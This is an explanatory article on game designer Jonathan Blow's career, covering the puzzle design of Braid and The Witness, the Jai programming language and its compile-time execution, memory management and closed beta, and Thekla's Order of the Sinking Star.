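# Jonathan Blow's career: Braid, The Witness, Thekla and the Jai programming language

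## Early programming work, Braid and The Witness, 1996–2016

Jonathan Blow (born 1971) is an American game designer and programmer. He directed the puzzle games *Braid* (2008), *The Witness* (2016) and *Order of the Sinking Star*, and runs Thekla, the studio behind the last two. *Order Of The Sinking Star Launches In October* (Stewart, 2026) gave that game's release date as 8 October 2026 and its size as more than 1,000 interconnected puzzles. Since 2014 Blow has also been designing Jai, a programming language he intends to replace C++, which programmers use to write most large games. Jai comes with a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

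In March 2018, Blow told the game scholar Jesper Juul in *Interview with Jonathan Blow* that he probably spends far more time programming than designing, although his design ideas lead the programming. Programming takes up so much of his time partly because he builds his own game engines, which many small studios license from other companies. An engine is the underlying program that draws a game, plays its sound and handles input, and the game's rules and levels are built on top of it.

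### Wulfram and the contract years

Blow left the University of California, Berkeley, less than a semester before finishing a double major in computer science and English. He spent six months at a business-software company, then took a contract at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, where he got the shooters *Doom* and *Doom II* running on a television set-top box. In early 1996 he and Bernt Habermeier, whom he knew from a student computing group, founded Bolt-Action Software in Oakland, California.

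Their game, *Wulfram*, was a 3D hovertank battle for up to 32 players that mixed shooting with strategy. It went into open testing on a commercial gaming network in July 1998. The company grew to fourteen people and folded in the dot-com crash in 2000. In 2020 Blow said he believed 1996 was the hardest moment in history to start a game company, because games were moving from 2D to 3D. That may be somewhat exaggerated, but a new team with no existing code had to work out 3D graphics and a 32-player network game at the same time. Blow was burned out for several years, but he said the experience was "how I became a good programmer".

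He then worked as a contractor for bigger studios on *Oddworld: Munch's Oddysee* (2001), *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003) and *Thief: Deadly Shadows*. For an IBM research project on servers that used a new kind of processor, the Cell, he proposed an online game in which giant robots attack a town. Blow wrote the graphics, the gameplay and the code that ran on each player's machine, while Atman Binstock wrote the server's physics from scratch. They showed the result to the publisher Electronic Arts, which by Blow's account was not impressed. He then took smaller jobs, including particle effects for the PlayStation 3 version of *Flow* and programming on the iPod music game *Phase*. He has described himself in these years as "just stumbling forward".

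In 2002, as a side project, Blow co-founded the Experimental Gameplay Workshop, a session at the annual Game Developers Conference where developers show prototypes with new mechanics. He told Juul that people at the conference complained every year that big-budget games never tried anything new, but he saw little action in response. He meant "experimental" fairly literally. An experimenter tries something specific and can find out whether it works, which Blow contrasted with doing a wacky thing for its own sake. When Juul suggested that the workshop's case for experiment had since won, Blow mostly declined the credit and attributed the change to ready-made engines and the internet.

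The other project was *The Inner Product*, a monthly technical column for the magazine *Game Developer*. A 2004 instalment, "Understanding Slerp, Then Not Using It", gives an idea of the level. Animation code constantly has to find in-between positions for two rotations. Programmers often store a rotation as a quaternion, four numbers that mark a point on a four-dimensional sphere. If *p* and *q* are two such points, θ is the angle between them and *t* runs from 0 to 1, the textbook method (slerp, for spherical linear interpolation) computes

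[sin((1−*t*)θ)·*p* + sin(*t*θ)·*q*] / sin θ

and so moves along the arc from *p* to *q* at constant speed. Blow's complaint was that this is slow, and that when a game blends three or more rotations the answer depends on the order in which it takes them. The cheap alternative computes (1−*t*)*p* + *tq*, a straight line through the inside of the sphere, and pushes the result back out to the surface. It follows the same arc and reaches the midpoint at the same time. It also extends to many rotations without caring about their order. All it gives up is constant speed, and Blow advised readers to make it their usual choice. The column assumes a reader who can follow the geometry, and its practical upshot is to delete code.

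### Braid

Blow had the idea for *Braid* in December 2004, on a trip to Thailand, and programmed a prototype. In Gamereactor's *Jonathan Blow talks Braid*, he explained that he kept its production values very low so that he could focus only on the gameplay. The idea came partly from his earlier prototype *Oracle Billiards*, in which the player saw the outcome of each shot before taking it. Billiards turned out to be too chaotic for that, so he moved to a simpler platform game in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* Showing the player the future proved informative but not much fun, and rewinding the past gave him more to explore.

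Blow began working on Braid in earnest in April 2005, part-time between consulting jobs. By December he had a version with the same number of worlds and puzzles as the finished game, and it won the design award at the 2006 Independent Games Festival. He thought it "looked extremely amateur", so he hired the webcomic artist David Hellman to make all the art. That took more than a year, and Blow used the time to tighten the puzzles. He discarded one world in which time had no direction, so the player could make only moves that would also work in reverse. For example, the player couldn't jump off a ledge that was too high to jump back onto.

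Blow deliberately gave *Braid* the surface of a platform game. He told the NYU Game Center that he uses familiar elements mostly as structure around whatever he thinks is new, since a ship made entirely of untested parts may never reach its destination. The new part of *Braid* is the rewind. The player controls a man named Tim and can hold a button at any moment, even after Tim has died, to run the level backwards as far as they like.

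In the first world the player enters, which is numbered 2, the rewind is little more than a generous undo button. The next world adds objects with a green glow, which the rewind does not affect. The state of a level can then be split into *R*, everything that rewinds, and *G*, everything that glows. Ordinary play moves both forward, while a rewind returns *R* to an earlier value and leaves *G* unchanged. If a level has only *R*, rewinding just restores positions the player has already been in. Adding *G* lets the player combine an old *R* with a new *G*, and some of those combinations can't be reached by running and jumping alone.

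An early puzzle in that world shows it with almost no other elements. A glowing key lies at the bottom of a pit, and a locked door is somewhere above.

1. Tim drops into the pit and picks up the key.
2. He tries to jump out. The walls are too high, and in an ordinary platform game the player would now have to start again.
3. The player rewinds. Tim belongs to *R*, so he travels back up the path of his own fall and lands on the ledge where he started.
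4. The key belongs to *G*, so it does not go back to the floor of the pit. Tim is standing on the ledge, at a moment before he ever jumped, with the key in his hand.
5. He walks to the door and unlocks it.

A player who has been using rewind to undo mistakes has to notice that the action that traps them here is also a step in the solution.

Later worlds change the rule again. In one, time follows Tim's position, running forward as he walks right, backward as he walks left, and stopping when he does. In another, each rewind produces a shadow Tim who carries out the actions just undone, so the player can do two things at once. A third gives Tim a ring that slows anything near it. In the last world, number 1, time runs backwards by default, and Blow uses this for the story. Tim has been searching for a princess taken by a monster. The final level appears to show her escaping from a knight and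 helping Tim along. When time reverses, the player sees her running from Tim and into the knight's arms.

Blow estimated that he spent more than $180,000 of his own money on *Braid*, much of it on Hellman's art and his own living costs. In mid-2007 he signed with Microsoft, which sold the game through its Xbox Live Arcade download service from 6 August 2008. He complained that Microsoft's certification process took time he would rather have spent on polish, but said the company did not interfere with the design. *Braid* became the highest-rated title on Xbox Live, and nine months after its release Ashton (2009), in *TIGInterview*, still called it the service's "darling hit". By 2014 Blow put its earnings at more than $4 million.

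*Braid* helped start the boom in independent games, but Blow told Juul that the first sign of it was *N+*, which came out earlier in 2008 and which he thought had sold between 70,000 and 100,000 copies. In 2010 he and several other successful developers set up Indie Fund to finance independent games. He was less fond of the community that grew up around such games, because he thought its welcoming philosophy did not take seriously how hard it is to make a good one.

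Critics thought *Braid* was too expensive for its length, and some players found it rigid and disliked its prose. Each jigsaw piece has its own puzzle, usually with one intended answer, and between worlds the player reads pages of elliptical text about Tim's regrets. The A.V. Club's *Game Designer Jonathan Blow*, an August 2008 interview, opens by arguing that the game is a system built to convey a definite meaning, and that a player who finds it stiff or dislikes the text may have missed the point. This is a poor defence because it would excuse any puzzle. It also claims more than Blow, who has said the story has more than one interpretation. Blow defended the text more modestly, telling Juul that designers at the time modelled their stories on action movies, and that he wanted to borrow from books such as Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities* instead. He thought of *Braid* as an illustrated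 book in which the gameplay is the text and the written passages are the pictures.

Blow has since come closer to the critics' view of the puzzles. In September 2026 he told Nintendo Life that he would not approve some of the levels for release today, according to a second-hand Russian account, PlayGround.ru's *Джонатан Блоу раскритиковал культовую Braid и назвал часть ее головоломок неудачными*. According to the headline, he called some of the game's puzzles unsuccessful. He had already gone back through the whole game for an anniversary edition in 2024.

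### The Witness

After *Braid*, Blow spent some months making prototypes and picked the one that worried him most. It needed a 3D engine, which he "absolutely didn't want to do", and he feared that a failure would put him back where he had been before 2008. According to *Time*, he began work on *The Witness* in 2008 and paid for it with the proceeds of *Braid*. His first budget was about $800,000.

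The player of *The Witness* wakes alone on an island covered with panels. To solve each one, the player draws a line through a grid from a round starting point to a rounded end, without letting the line cross itself. The idea went back to about 2002, when Blow was thinking about a game in which wizards cast spells by drawing shapes with the mouse. Another source was *Myst* (1993), also set on a deserted island. Blow admired it but disliked that players had to click on machinery without knowing what they were doing. Because every panel in *The Witness* uses the same action, the player always knows how to enter a solution and only has to work out what the panel requires.

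*The Witness* doesn't explain its rules in words. Francis (2016) quotes Blow wondering which forms of communication besides language people might still refine, even if never to the same degree. The opening minutes show how he taught the rules without language. PopMatters' *The Witness* describes a door in a dark passage, with a panel that shows a single line with a circle at one end. The player can only trace the line from the circle to the other end, which opens the door. This teaches the player what a start and an end look like, and that drawing affects the world. Outside, in a walled garden, cables lead to panels with simple mazes, where the player traces lines in the same way but some routes are dead ends.

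The puzzles then introduce symbols. A small grid might have one white square and one black square in its cells. The panel's sound and look show the player at once that a line passing between the squares works and a line leaving both on the same side fails. Several rules would fit this result. The line might have to touch both squares, cut the grid in half, or keep the colours apart. The next grids have more squares in more awkward places, where touching every square or dividing the grid evenly is not enough, so the player can reject the first two guesses. Blow wanted players to have "miniature epiphanies over and over again", and thought that explaining a new idea straight away would ruin the epiphany.

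The Witness has more than 650 puzzles in eleven regions, which mostly build on one idea each. A player who gets stuck can try another. Later panels depend on things outside the grid, such as the branches of a tree behind the panel that match the lines on it. Blow told Juul that the team explored all the ways such a world could convey information about a solution, including shadows, sound, colour and even the shader, the code that computes how light bounces off a surface. He said the discipline was to make everything as obvious as possible while knowing that people would not see it. He knew of at least two experienced puzzle players who got an early copy, reached the end and never found half the game. They had not realised that lines also run through the scenery, and that a player can trace them from the right spot.

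He had made *Braid* almost alone (he used its code in a 2011 talk on programming independent games), but he had to hire people to make all this, so he founded Thekla, which shares its name with a city in Calvino's novel. He told Juul that running a company was never a life goal and that he did it for "the freedom to make interesting things". He ruled out publishers for the same reason, because he thought the projects they pay for allow little freedom.

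From December 2009 Blow worked on The Witness with one full-time artist and one full-time programmer. The team had about fifteen people at its largest and eight full-time members by 2015. An architecture firm and a landscape architecture firm helped design the island. At the Penny Arcade Expo in 2010, Blow put the game on a friend's table without a sign and stayed away, to see how people played without being told what it was. People who later watched video of the game worried that it was just a lot of mazes. Blow answered that footage cannot show "what happens in the player's mind".

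Developing the engine took up much of the following years. Blow said he built it because the engines on sale when work began, such as Unity and Unreal, could not do what the game needed, and because owning the code gave him control over every element. He also wants people to be able to play his games for a long time, which is harder to promise if another company can stop supporting the engine.

The island in The Witness is one continuous space, with no loading between areas, so several people often had to edit the same place at once. Version-control systems, which track changes to files, commonly handle this by locking a file while one person works on it. Thekla instead saved the world as text, as programmers had long done with source code, and gave each of its roughly 10,000 objects a separate file. Two people could then work side by side, even offline. Their changes conflicted only if both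 had edited the same object, and the conflict appeared as text that a person could read.

As the engine grew more demanding, Blow gave up on releasing *The Witness* for the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360. He aimed to release it at the PlayStation 4's launch in 2013 but missed that date. In May 2014, more than five years into development, he wrote in PlayStation Blog's *The Witness on PS4* (2014) that the release date was still officially "when it's done". The design kept growing too. He said in GamesRadar's *Jonathan Blow interview* that he had got to much of what he knew how to reach with the rewind in *Braid*, but that *The Witness* had so much left to explore that he had to stop at some point to ship it.

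By February 2015 the *Braid* money had run out and Blow had to look for more. *The Witness* ultimately cost just under $6 million, more than seven times its original budget. It came out on 26 January 2016 for Windows and PlayStation 4 at $39.99, which some people thought steep for an independent game. PlayStation Blog's *The Witness* reports his estimate that completing everything would take around 100 hours. First-week revenue passed $5 million, equivalent to about 125,000 copies at full price, and nearly covered the cost of development. Blow had been in debt shortly before the release, but this was a good result for seven years' work without a publisher.

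Reviews of *The Witness* were mostly very good, averaging 87 out of 100 on Metacritic, and there was enough praise for Blow as a genius to provoke a reaction. The New Inquiry's *Taming the Inexplicable* noted writers "seemingly falling over themselves" to call him one. Eruditorum Press' *A Witness To Its Own Myopia*, which calls the game a "would-be masterpiece", still finds "genuine elegance" in the way the line puzzles unfold. Few critics attacked the puzzle panels, objecting instead to what surrounds them: an island of stone figures, audio recordings of quotations from the Buddha and B.F. Skinner, and film clips, none of which adds up to a plain story.

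Julie Muncy made the case most sharply in *Wired*. Blow had said he wanted to make games for people who read *Gravity's Rainbow*, Thomas Pynchon's long and difficult novel. Muncy replied that the novel is full of love for its world and the people in it, while the game felt lifeless: "It's hard, but empty." Two years later Blow discussed Pynchon with Juul, though not in response to Muncy. He said he had meant the density and subtlety of the book's ideas, many of which any given reader will miss, himself included. He doubted that a game could come near a novel in number of ideas, because writing is so much easier than programming something that works. He also praised the book's freedom and joy in the middle of its darkness, and said he could not think of a game that had managed the same. That comes close to granting Muncy's point, though it doesn't count against the puzzles, which contain most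 of the game's ideas.

Juul also complained that he had felt punished at times, though in a good way. Blow acknowledged that the game is hard and that even a player who understands what it is doing may walk into a room and not know what to look at. There is "no recipe you can follow", he said, and sometimes a player has to leave and come back. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Wot I Think* called the open island a "double-edged sword" but said that a stricter route could have removed one of the game's greatest strengths. Some players got motion sickness from the narrow field of view and the bobbing camera, and Blow said the team was working on a patch with settings for both.

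Towards the end of work on *The Witness*, Blow became frustrated enough with C++ to start designing a language to replace it.

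## The Jai programming language and compiler, 2014–2026

In mid-September 2014, sixteen months before *The Witness* came out, Blow argued for a new language in a talk to other programmers on the streaming site Twitch, which lasted about an hour and a half. Wawro (2014), in *Jon Blow on building a new programming language for games*, reported that he put the recording on YouTube on 19 September. Blow started work on the language later that month, according to a primer that Jorge Rodriguez compiled from Blow's videos, quoted in *The Jai Programming Language* (2016). "Jai" was apparently only a placeholder, but no other name has replaced it.

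### The case against C++

Many of Blow's complaints were about friction, the small chores that C++ adds to a programmer's work. C++ programmers typically declare a function in a header file, write its body in another file, and must keep the two consistent. As a program grows, a few lines in the middle of a function may become a small function of their own, and later one that the whole program uses. C++ has a different syntax for each, and Blow wanted to move the same code from one role to the next with hardly any editing.

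He also questioned RAII ("resource acquisition is initialization"), the C++ convention of tying each resource, such as an open file or a block of memory, to an object that releases it when the object is destroyed. Memory is the resource that games use most, and Blow thought that wrapping every piece of it in an object made programmers write a lot of code for little benefit.

Game programmers knew most of this and kept using C++ anyway. *A new programming language for games, Annotated* (Shamus Young, 2015), which explains the talk to non-programmers, attributes this to C++'s huge stock of free libraries, the many programmers available to hire and the ease of getting almost any question answered. A new language starts with none of these advantages.

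Blow did not want what he called a "big agenda" language, built around one grand idea. His examples included functional programming, which in its strict form forbids functions from changing anything outside themselves. Young points out that games consist largely of such changes. A single shot, for example, may hit a barrel, set off an explosion and kill the marine who fired it.

Of the newer general-purpose languages, Blow liked Go but rejected it for its garbage collector and its model of concurrency (how it runs several tasks at once), according to *Ideas about a new programming language for games*, a set of notes on the talk. A garbage collector is the part of a running program that frees memory no longer in use. A game that draws 60 frames a second has under 17 milliseconds for each, so a badly timed collection can cause a stutter. Rust has no garbage collector, but Blow thought its design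 put too much emphasis on safety, which was not his first priority for games. Rust was also new, and did not reach version 1.0 until the following year.

Klyga (2014), in *Language for Game Development talk*, told D's mailing list that Blow considered D the language most likely to win over game programmers, if it could work smoothly with their existing C++ code. One reply to Klyga (2014) objected that languages such as Algol 68, Ada and Turbo Pascal had met many of Blow's wishes decades earlier and that the industry had chosen other languages. Another D user saw little point in a new language that overlapped almost completely with existing ones. The first objection is historically accurate but doesn't help a programmer who needs a tool now, and the overlap was partly deliberate, since Blow meant to start from C and improve it.

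Blow has also estimated the possible saving, though accounts differ on the figure. In July 2018, nearly four years into the work, he claimed that a language designed for games could make development more than 50% more efficient. The other figure, "at least 20%", has no such firm date or wording and may be an earlier, more cautious estimate. Both are estimates rather than measurements, and they are closer than they look if the first refers to output and the second to time. Someone who works 50% more efficiently finishes the same job in two-thirds of the time, which saves a third.

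At the talk, Blow said, "We are literally killing ourselves every project, deathmarching to get games done." A sceptic in OSnews' *building a new programming language for games* replied that poor project management causes death marches far more than the choice of language does. That seems right about the worst cases. A language also speeds up only the programming, so if programming is half the work on a game, cutting it by a fifth shortens the project by a tenth at best.

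### Running code inside the compiler

Jai's most distinctive feature is that the compiler can run any part of the program while compiling it. The programmer asks for this with the directive `#run`. Here is a short program that prepares a table of squares:

```
#import "Basic";

make_squares :: () -> [10] int {
    table: [10] int;
    for 0..9  table[it] = it * it;
    return table;
}

squares := #run make_squares();

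main :: () {
    print("%\n", squares[7]);
}
```

The declarations and `#run` use the syntax shown in *Four Years of Jai* (McCarthy, 2024) and *i am really enjoying the jai language* (DemonKingSwarn, 2026). Blow still changes the syntax occasionally, so older examples may not compile.

When the compiler reaches `#run`, it translates `make_squares` and executes it. The loop goes from 0 to 9, with `it` standing for the current number, and produces the squares from 0 to 81. The compiler stores these ten numbers in the finished program, where they take up 80 bytes. When someone later starts the program, it looks up the entry at position 7 and prints 49 without squaring anything. If each entry took a second to compute, compilation would take longer, but the program would start just as fast.

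C++ can also compute such a table during compilation, but it restricts what code may do then. Jai code can read files or call outside libraries, and in an early demonstration Blow ran a small shooting game inside the compiler.

A `#run` can also produce more code. Smári McCarthy, a former member of Iceland's parliament who runs a data company, uses this in a program that recognises the names of mathematical functions such as "sin" and "cos". During compilation, a function goes through his list of names and writes out, as text, the code that connects each name to the right operation. The directive `#insert` then places that text in the program as if he had typed it. If he adds a name to the list, the next compilation generates the code to handle it. McCarthy advises using this kind of metaprogramming sparingly because it can make a program confusing.

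Code running in the compiler can also inspect or change the syntax tree, the compiler's internal representation of the program. A studio could use this to enforce its own coding rules, for example by rejecting any function that ignores an error, without a separate checking tool.

The same mechanism replaces the build system. A large C++ program usually needs instructions on which files to compile and with what settings, and programmers write them in a separate language such as CMake. In Jai they are ordinary Jai code. DemonKingSwarn, who joined the beta in March 2026, published a complete example. The file contains a function called `build` and the line `#run build();`. While compiling the file, the compiler runs the function, which does the following:

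1. It creates a workspace, a separate compilation with its own settings.
2. It sets the name of the program to produce.
3. It adds the program's main source file to the workspace, which the compiler then compiles.
4. It tells the compiler to produce no program from the build file itself, which has now done its job.

Because this is a normal program, it can also run tests or choose different code for different machines. The drawback is that compiling a stranger's Jai code also runs it, with the same file access as the compiler. This matters less to a studio that writes nearly all its own code than it would to a public community sharing thousands of packages.

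### Memory and the argument with Rust

Jai has no garbage collector and does not follow RAII. The programmer decides when to free memory, and the language has features meant to make this less tedious. For example, the keyword `defer` lets a programmer write cleanup code directly below the line that makes it necessary. The cleanup then runs when execution leaves the enclosing block, whether it reaches the end or returns early.

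The larger idea is to free memory in batches. Most programs work in repeating cycles, such as the frames of a game, and Jai supplies a temporary allocator for data that only has to last one cycle. In its simplest form, such an allocator owns one large block and a position *p*, which starts at 0. A request for *n* bytes receives the space beginning at *p*, and *p* increases by *n*. At the end of the frame, the program sets *p* back to 0. That one assignment can free the memory from ten thousand small requests, so the programmer doesn't have to track each one.

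Each thread of a Jai program also has a context, which records the current default allocator and logging function. A programmer can change the allocator for a single call, and any function reached through that call will use the new allocator if it relies on the default. Valentin Ignatev, who has been in Jai's beta since September 2023 and works full-time on a game in the language, finds temporary allocation makes Jai feel almost like a garbage-collected language, according to daily.dev's summary of an interview with him.

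Temporary storage is less safe than garbage collection. If part of the game keeps a pointer to temporary data after the frame ends, it points to memory that the next frame is reusing. The program may then crash or keep running with incorrect data. A garbage collector prevents this by keeping the data for as long as anything refers to it. Rust prevents it with the borrow checker, the part of its compiler that rejects code that might use memory unsafely.

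Rust's borrow checker enforces two main rules. A reference may not outlive the data it refers to, and at any moment a piece of data may have either any number of read-only references or exactly one reference that can change it. Suppose a program keeps a reference to one monster in a list and then adds another monster. If the list no longer fits in its block of memory, the program moves it to a bigger one, but the reference still points to the old block. Rust doesn't allow this code to compile, while C++ and Jai do.

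These rules are awkward for games because game objects often refer to each other. A missile has to keep track of its target for several seconds, while the target may move, take damage or die. In a 2018 conference talk on this problem in Rust, the game programmer Catherine West proposed keeping the objects in arrays and having the missile store its target's slot number instead of a reference. If the target died and a new monster took its slot, the missile would chase the wrong monster, so each slot also has a generation counter that goes up whenever a new object takes the slot. The missile stores the slot number *i* and the counter's value *g*, and its target still exists only if the counter of slot *i* still equals *g*.

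Blow answered with his own video. Metacast's *Jonathan Blow on Programming Language Design* (2025) lists it as background to a podcast on which he discussed safety and performance again. In the video he argued that the borrow checker had not solved West's problem. The borrow checker treats a slot number as an ordinary number, so West had moved the dangerous reference to where the compiler no longer checked it. The generation counter solved the problem, and C++ programmers had used such counters for years. In Blow's view, Rust had made West do a great deal of work for a solution she could have had without it.

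He is right about the counter, but Rust's defenders can fairly reply that a stale slot number in ordinary Rust can produce the wrong monster or stop the program, but can't corrupt unrelated memory. The borrow checker also rules out data races, in which two threads access the same data at once and at least one changes it. These bugs are among the hardest to reproduce. West herself credited Rust with pushing her towards the better design early, though Blow would presumably reply that an experienced programmer doesn't need the push.

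Blow's argument is strongest for offline puzzle games, the kind he makes. A memory bug in such a game usually just crashes it, and a small expert team may reasonably prefer to fix a few of those bugs and work faster the rest of the time. In an online game, the same bug could let an attacker take over a player's computer.

Safety is also a matter of degree. Young imagines a program that has 20 space marines and tries to access number 25, and says he might rather have it crash so that he can find the mistake. Rust does more or less that, and so does Jai unless the programmer turns the check off. The dispute is mainly about stale references.

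### Compile speed and users' verdicts

Blow said in MonsterVine's *Order of the Sinking Star Interview* that making a whole game in Jai had made programming "a lot more fun", and that the simplest reason was how quickly he could make a change and try it. The best public measurement comes from McCarthy, whose main Jai program had about 44,000 lines in December 2024 and compiled in about 1.3 seconds, or about 34,000 lines a second, on a computer he called reasonable by 2018 standards. That time includes his build script, his metaprograms and the production of three executables. More than two thirds of it went to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components that turns the program into machine instructions, so the parts specific to Jai took less than half a second.

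McCarthy also reports that a C++ program of about 19,000 lines took 45 minutes to compile on the same machine. This is a poor comparison because seven lines a second is extremely slow even for C++, and a C++ program often includes far more library code than its own line count suggests. A fair test would compile the same program in both languages.

McCarthy's essay is still the most useful account of Jai by an outsider. He joined the beta in early 2020, as roughly its twentieth member, and a year or so later chose Jai for the database engine at the centre of his company. Programs he rewrote in Jai from C++ or Python were usually about 30% shorter. He had problems with the compiler a few times, but none stopped his work. As a precaution, he wrote most of the engine's tests in Python and documented the design so that he could rewrite it in another language if Jai's development ended. His complaints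 were mostly small, such as thin support for testing, inconsistent naming and outdated documentation.

Other beta users agree on the main points. In *Examples of Metaprogramming*, Marchetti (2025), who is making a strategy game in his spare time, praises the fast compilation and calls the metaprogramming the most comprehensive he has used. *My Experience With Jai (Part 1)*, from January 2023, describes a programmer converting his own C engine using the roughly 70 example files that come with the compiler. Ignatev is less comfortable with how Jai handles the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program) and contexts in separately compiled libraries.

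These people are self-selected. They asked for access to an unfinished language and liked it enough to write about it, and someone who gave up after a weekend would be less likely to publish an essay. Their agreement is decent evidence that Jai works and compiles quickly, but much weaker evidence of how well it would suit an average team. Nobody has tested Blow's 50 percent figure.

### The closed beta

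Thekla decides who gets the compiler, so outsiders can't check any of this. The restriction affects people inside the beta too. *Learning Jai via Advent of Code* describes solving an annual set of programming puzzles in 4,821 lines of Jai, without being able to compare solutions with other people's the way users of public languages can. McCarthy could hire only from the beta's chat group if he wanted someone with Jai experience. In a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's essay (2025), one commenter found Jai intriguing but refused to spend energy on a closed-source language, while accepting that Blow might want privacy until the design settled.

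There is a reasonable case for keeping Jai private, because a designer with a few hundred users can still remove a bad feature without breaking a hundred thousand people's programs. Jai also has an unusually demanding test in *Order of the Sinking Star*, which began as a small engine test for the language, according to PCGamesN's *Ten years in the making, Jonathan Blow's new game*. Blow told MonsterVine that no other language had ever had its design honed on a commercial-quality video game. That is too strong, since the studio Naughty Dog built its own Lisp dialect and shipped PlayStation 2 games in it. One game from one studio is also a narrow test, because its programmers can ask Blow what he meant.

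By late 2024 Blow had named three problems to solve before a public beta. He wanted macros that could rewrite code more freely while remaining easy to debug. Compiling on one kind of machine for another still caused trouble, partly because the compiler and the finished program might need different versions of the same library. Finally, a program and a library it loads might define the contents of the context differently, which is the problem Ignatev ran into. Money for compiler work was also short.

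Jai has had some influence on other languages because anyone could watch Blow design it. Capy, a small language for experiments with compile-time execution, is largely inspired by Jai, Odin and Zig, according to its project page. The creator of another language, Coil, who posts as j, says he "stole" the idea of a metaprogram from Blow.

People often claim that Jai influenced Odin and Zig. Some influence on both is likely, especially on Odin, but the evidence is resemblance and dates. Both languages appeared in 2016, after Blow's first videos. Odin looks a great deal like Jai, with the same double colon for constants and a similar context that carries the allocator, but its documentation lists Pascal, C, Go, Oberon-2, Newsqueak and GLSL as influences, not Jai. Like Jai, Zig runs ordinary code during compilation, but it doesn't let that code read files or use the network, and its programmers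 usually pass allocators from function to function by hand. People who claim that Jai influenced Zig usually don't cite a statement from its creator, Andrew Kelley.

The latest version on record is closed beta 0.2.026, from 21 February 2026. In December 2025 Thekla had promised to open-source the engine of *Order of the Sinking Star* not too long after the game's release. The studio wrote the engine in Jai, so it would be of little use without the compiler. The game came out on 8 October 2026, and Takahashi (2026) confirmed in *How Thekla created Order of the Sinking Star with 1,500 puzzles* that the team had built it with its own language and engine. By early December 2026 there was still no sign of a public compiler.

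## Thekla after The Witness, 2016–2026

Thekla started work on *Order of the Sinking Star* in 2016, the year it released *The Witness*. In *The Creator Of Braid And The Witness Reveals His Most Ambitious Puzzle* (Stewart, 2025), Blow says the game was "originally supposed to just be the proof of concept" for Jai, but that once the team got going he wanted it to be really good. He expected it to take less time than *The Witness*, which took seven years.

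Blow gave a fuller history to the Chinese games writer 泥头车 (2026), in *《沉星之序》制作人乔纳森·布洛访谈*. The plan was to license four existing puzzle games, extend their rules and merge them. Blow thought this would mostly mean making more levels, though the engine was still very simple. He now finds that hard to believe, since he knew from the start that merging games would make the result grow. In 2021 the team became alarmed that it had been working for five years, not yet knowing that it was only halfway through. Blow said that studios in that position usually cut features, but his kept adding them. It did set a target size for the four worlds, because a world that grew too large would feel like a separate game and obscure the idea of combining the four.

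### Language, engine and game

Because the same few people built the language, engine and game together, they could fix a problem wherever the fix was easiest. They could change Jai if some part of the game was awkward to write, or change the engine if a scene drew too slowly.

Blow gave the map as an example of what this gained. He told Marvin (2026), in *对谈Jonathan Blow与Arc Games负责人*, that the camera can pull back smoothly from a walking character to a view of the whole world, and that general-purpose engines often stutter when doing this. He compared those engines to heavy trucks and his own to a light sports car, but conceded that his couldn't handle the mass of detailed art in a big-budget game. He offered no side-by-side test. 泥头车 suggested to him that the zoom was very cool but that the game wouldn't lose much without it. Valentine (2026), in *10 Hours With Johnathan Blow's New Puzzle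 Game*, did find it useful, and liked backing out to a small version of the map, crossing it quickly and dropping in somewhere else.

The early engine couldn't support the more complex ideas, so the team had to keep extending it, and Blow's work on the compiler took time away from the game. Stewart attributes the near-decade between releases to the language, but that is probably only part of the reason. McCarthy's company chose Jai for its database engine in about 2021, when the game was half done, so an unfinished compiler can't account for most of the second five years. The growth of the game explains them better.

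When Marvin asked whether he had ever doubted that Jai was worth it, Blow said that developers who keep reconsidering rarely finish long projects. He reviews progress every few months and adjusts. His advice to young developers was more conventional. He said they should use Unity or Unreal to try out ideas quickly, and build their own tools only if they planned to stay with one kind of game and the existing engines kept getting in the way.

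### The Braid remake and the publisher

Thekla released one game during this period, *Braid, Anniversary Edition*, in May 2024. It had repainted art, reworked sound, many hours of recorded commentary and, according to PC Gamer's *Jonathan Blow*, 40 new or redesigned levels. Blow later said on a livestream that it had sold very badly and that Thekla could not afford to pay people to work on the compiler. Because Thekla depended on income from its games, the poor sales also slowed the development of Jai.

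Takahashi reports that Thekla was also in danger of running out of money a couple of years before the new game's October 2026 release, and that Blow didn't necessarily want to spend everything *The Witness* had earned on one project. Thekla signed with the publisher Arc Games, which gave it the money to finish the game as Blow wanted.

This was a change for someone who had founded a studio partly to avoid publishers. Blow gave PCGamesN a different reason, that "the internet is so noisy" and a game needs help to get noticed. Both reasons could be true, but the shortage of money was presumably more urgent. He told Marvin that he wanted a publisher that understood how people make games and didn't treat the games as lottery tickets. He said Arc's earlier releases persuaded him. Arc had been the North American arm of the Chinese company Perfect World and then part of the Embracer group, before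 its managers bought it out. Its chief operating officer, Jason Park, said that a developer Arc had worked with introduced the company to Blow, and that people at Arc had played a very early prototype.

### Four games on one grid

In *Sokoban*, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck. Many designers have since written variations, often as free browser games. Blow told PCGamesN that he chose four of them for their "combinatoric potential", and he turned each into a world.

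| World | Original game | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Hearty Heroes of Hauling | *Heroes of Sokoban*, by Jonah Ostroff | Each hero moves objects in a different way |
| The Mirror Isles | *Mirror Isles*, by Alan Hazelden | Mirrors carry the character across gaps and can make copies of him |
| Skipping Stones to Lonely Homes | The game of the same name, by Alan Hazelden | Stones skip across water in a straight line until they hit land |
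| Vault of the Beamcasters | *Promesst*, by Sean Barrett | Gems power coloured beams that change what the character can do |

The player can't always choose when the heroes use their abilities. The warrior can push a whole line of objects. The thief can't push, and she always drags along any object directly behind her. The wizard swaps places with an object whenever he can, even if the player only wants him to walk. In Barrett's world, a yellow beam lets a character standing in it smash boulders, a red beam lets him pass through red barriers, and a green beam lets him walk through walls. Where two beams cross, he gets both powers.

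Blow got the idea of combining games from the symbols in *The Witness*, which players learn separately and then encounter together. In *We Spoke to Order of the Sinking Star Creator Jonathan Blow* (La Pine and Rodriguez, 2026), he said he wanted to repeat the experiment with entire games. He calls the result a "game design supercollider". He told Stewart that designers usually build up a game's rules to a peak and then end the game, so most games finish at about the same level of complexity. He reasoned that starting from complete games might get him past that level.

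The grid made combining the games feasible. Each object fits in one square and moves along the same lines, so a designer can predict what a stone from one game will do to a hero from another. Blow told nicolith (2026), in *「異なるゲームをぶつけ、大爆発を起こす」*, that combining *Monster Hunter* with a racing game might also produce something interesting, but that it wasn't what he was after.

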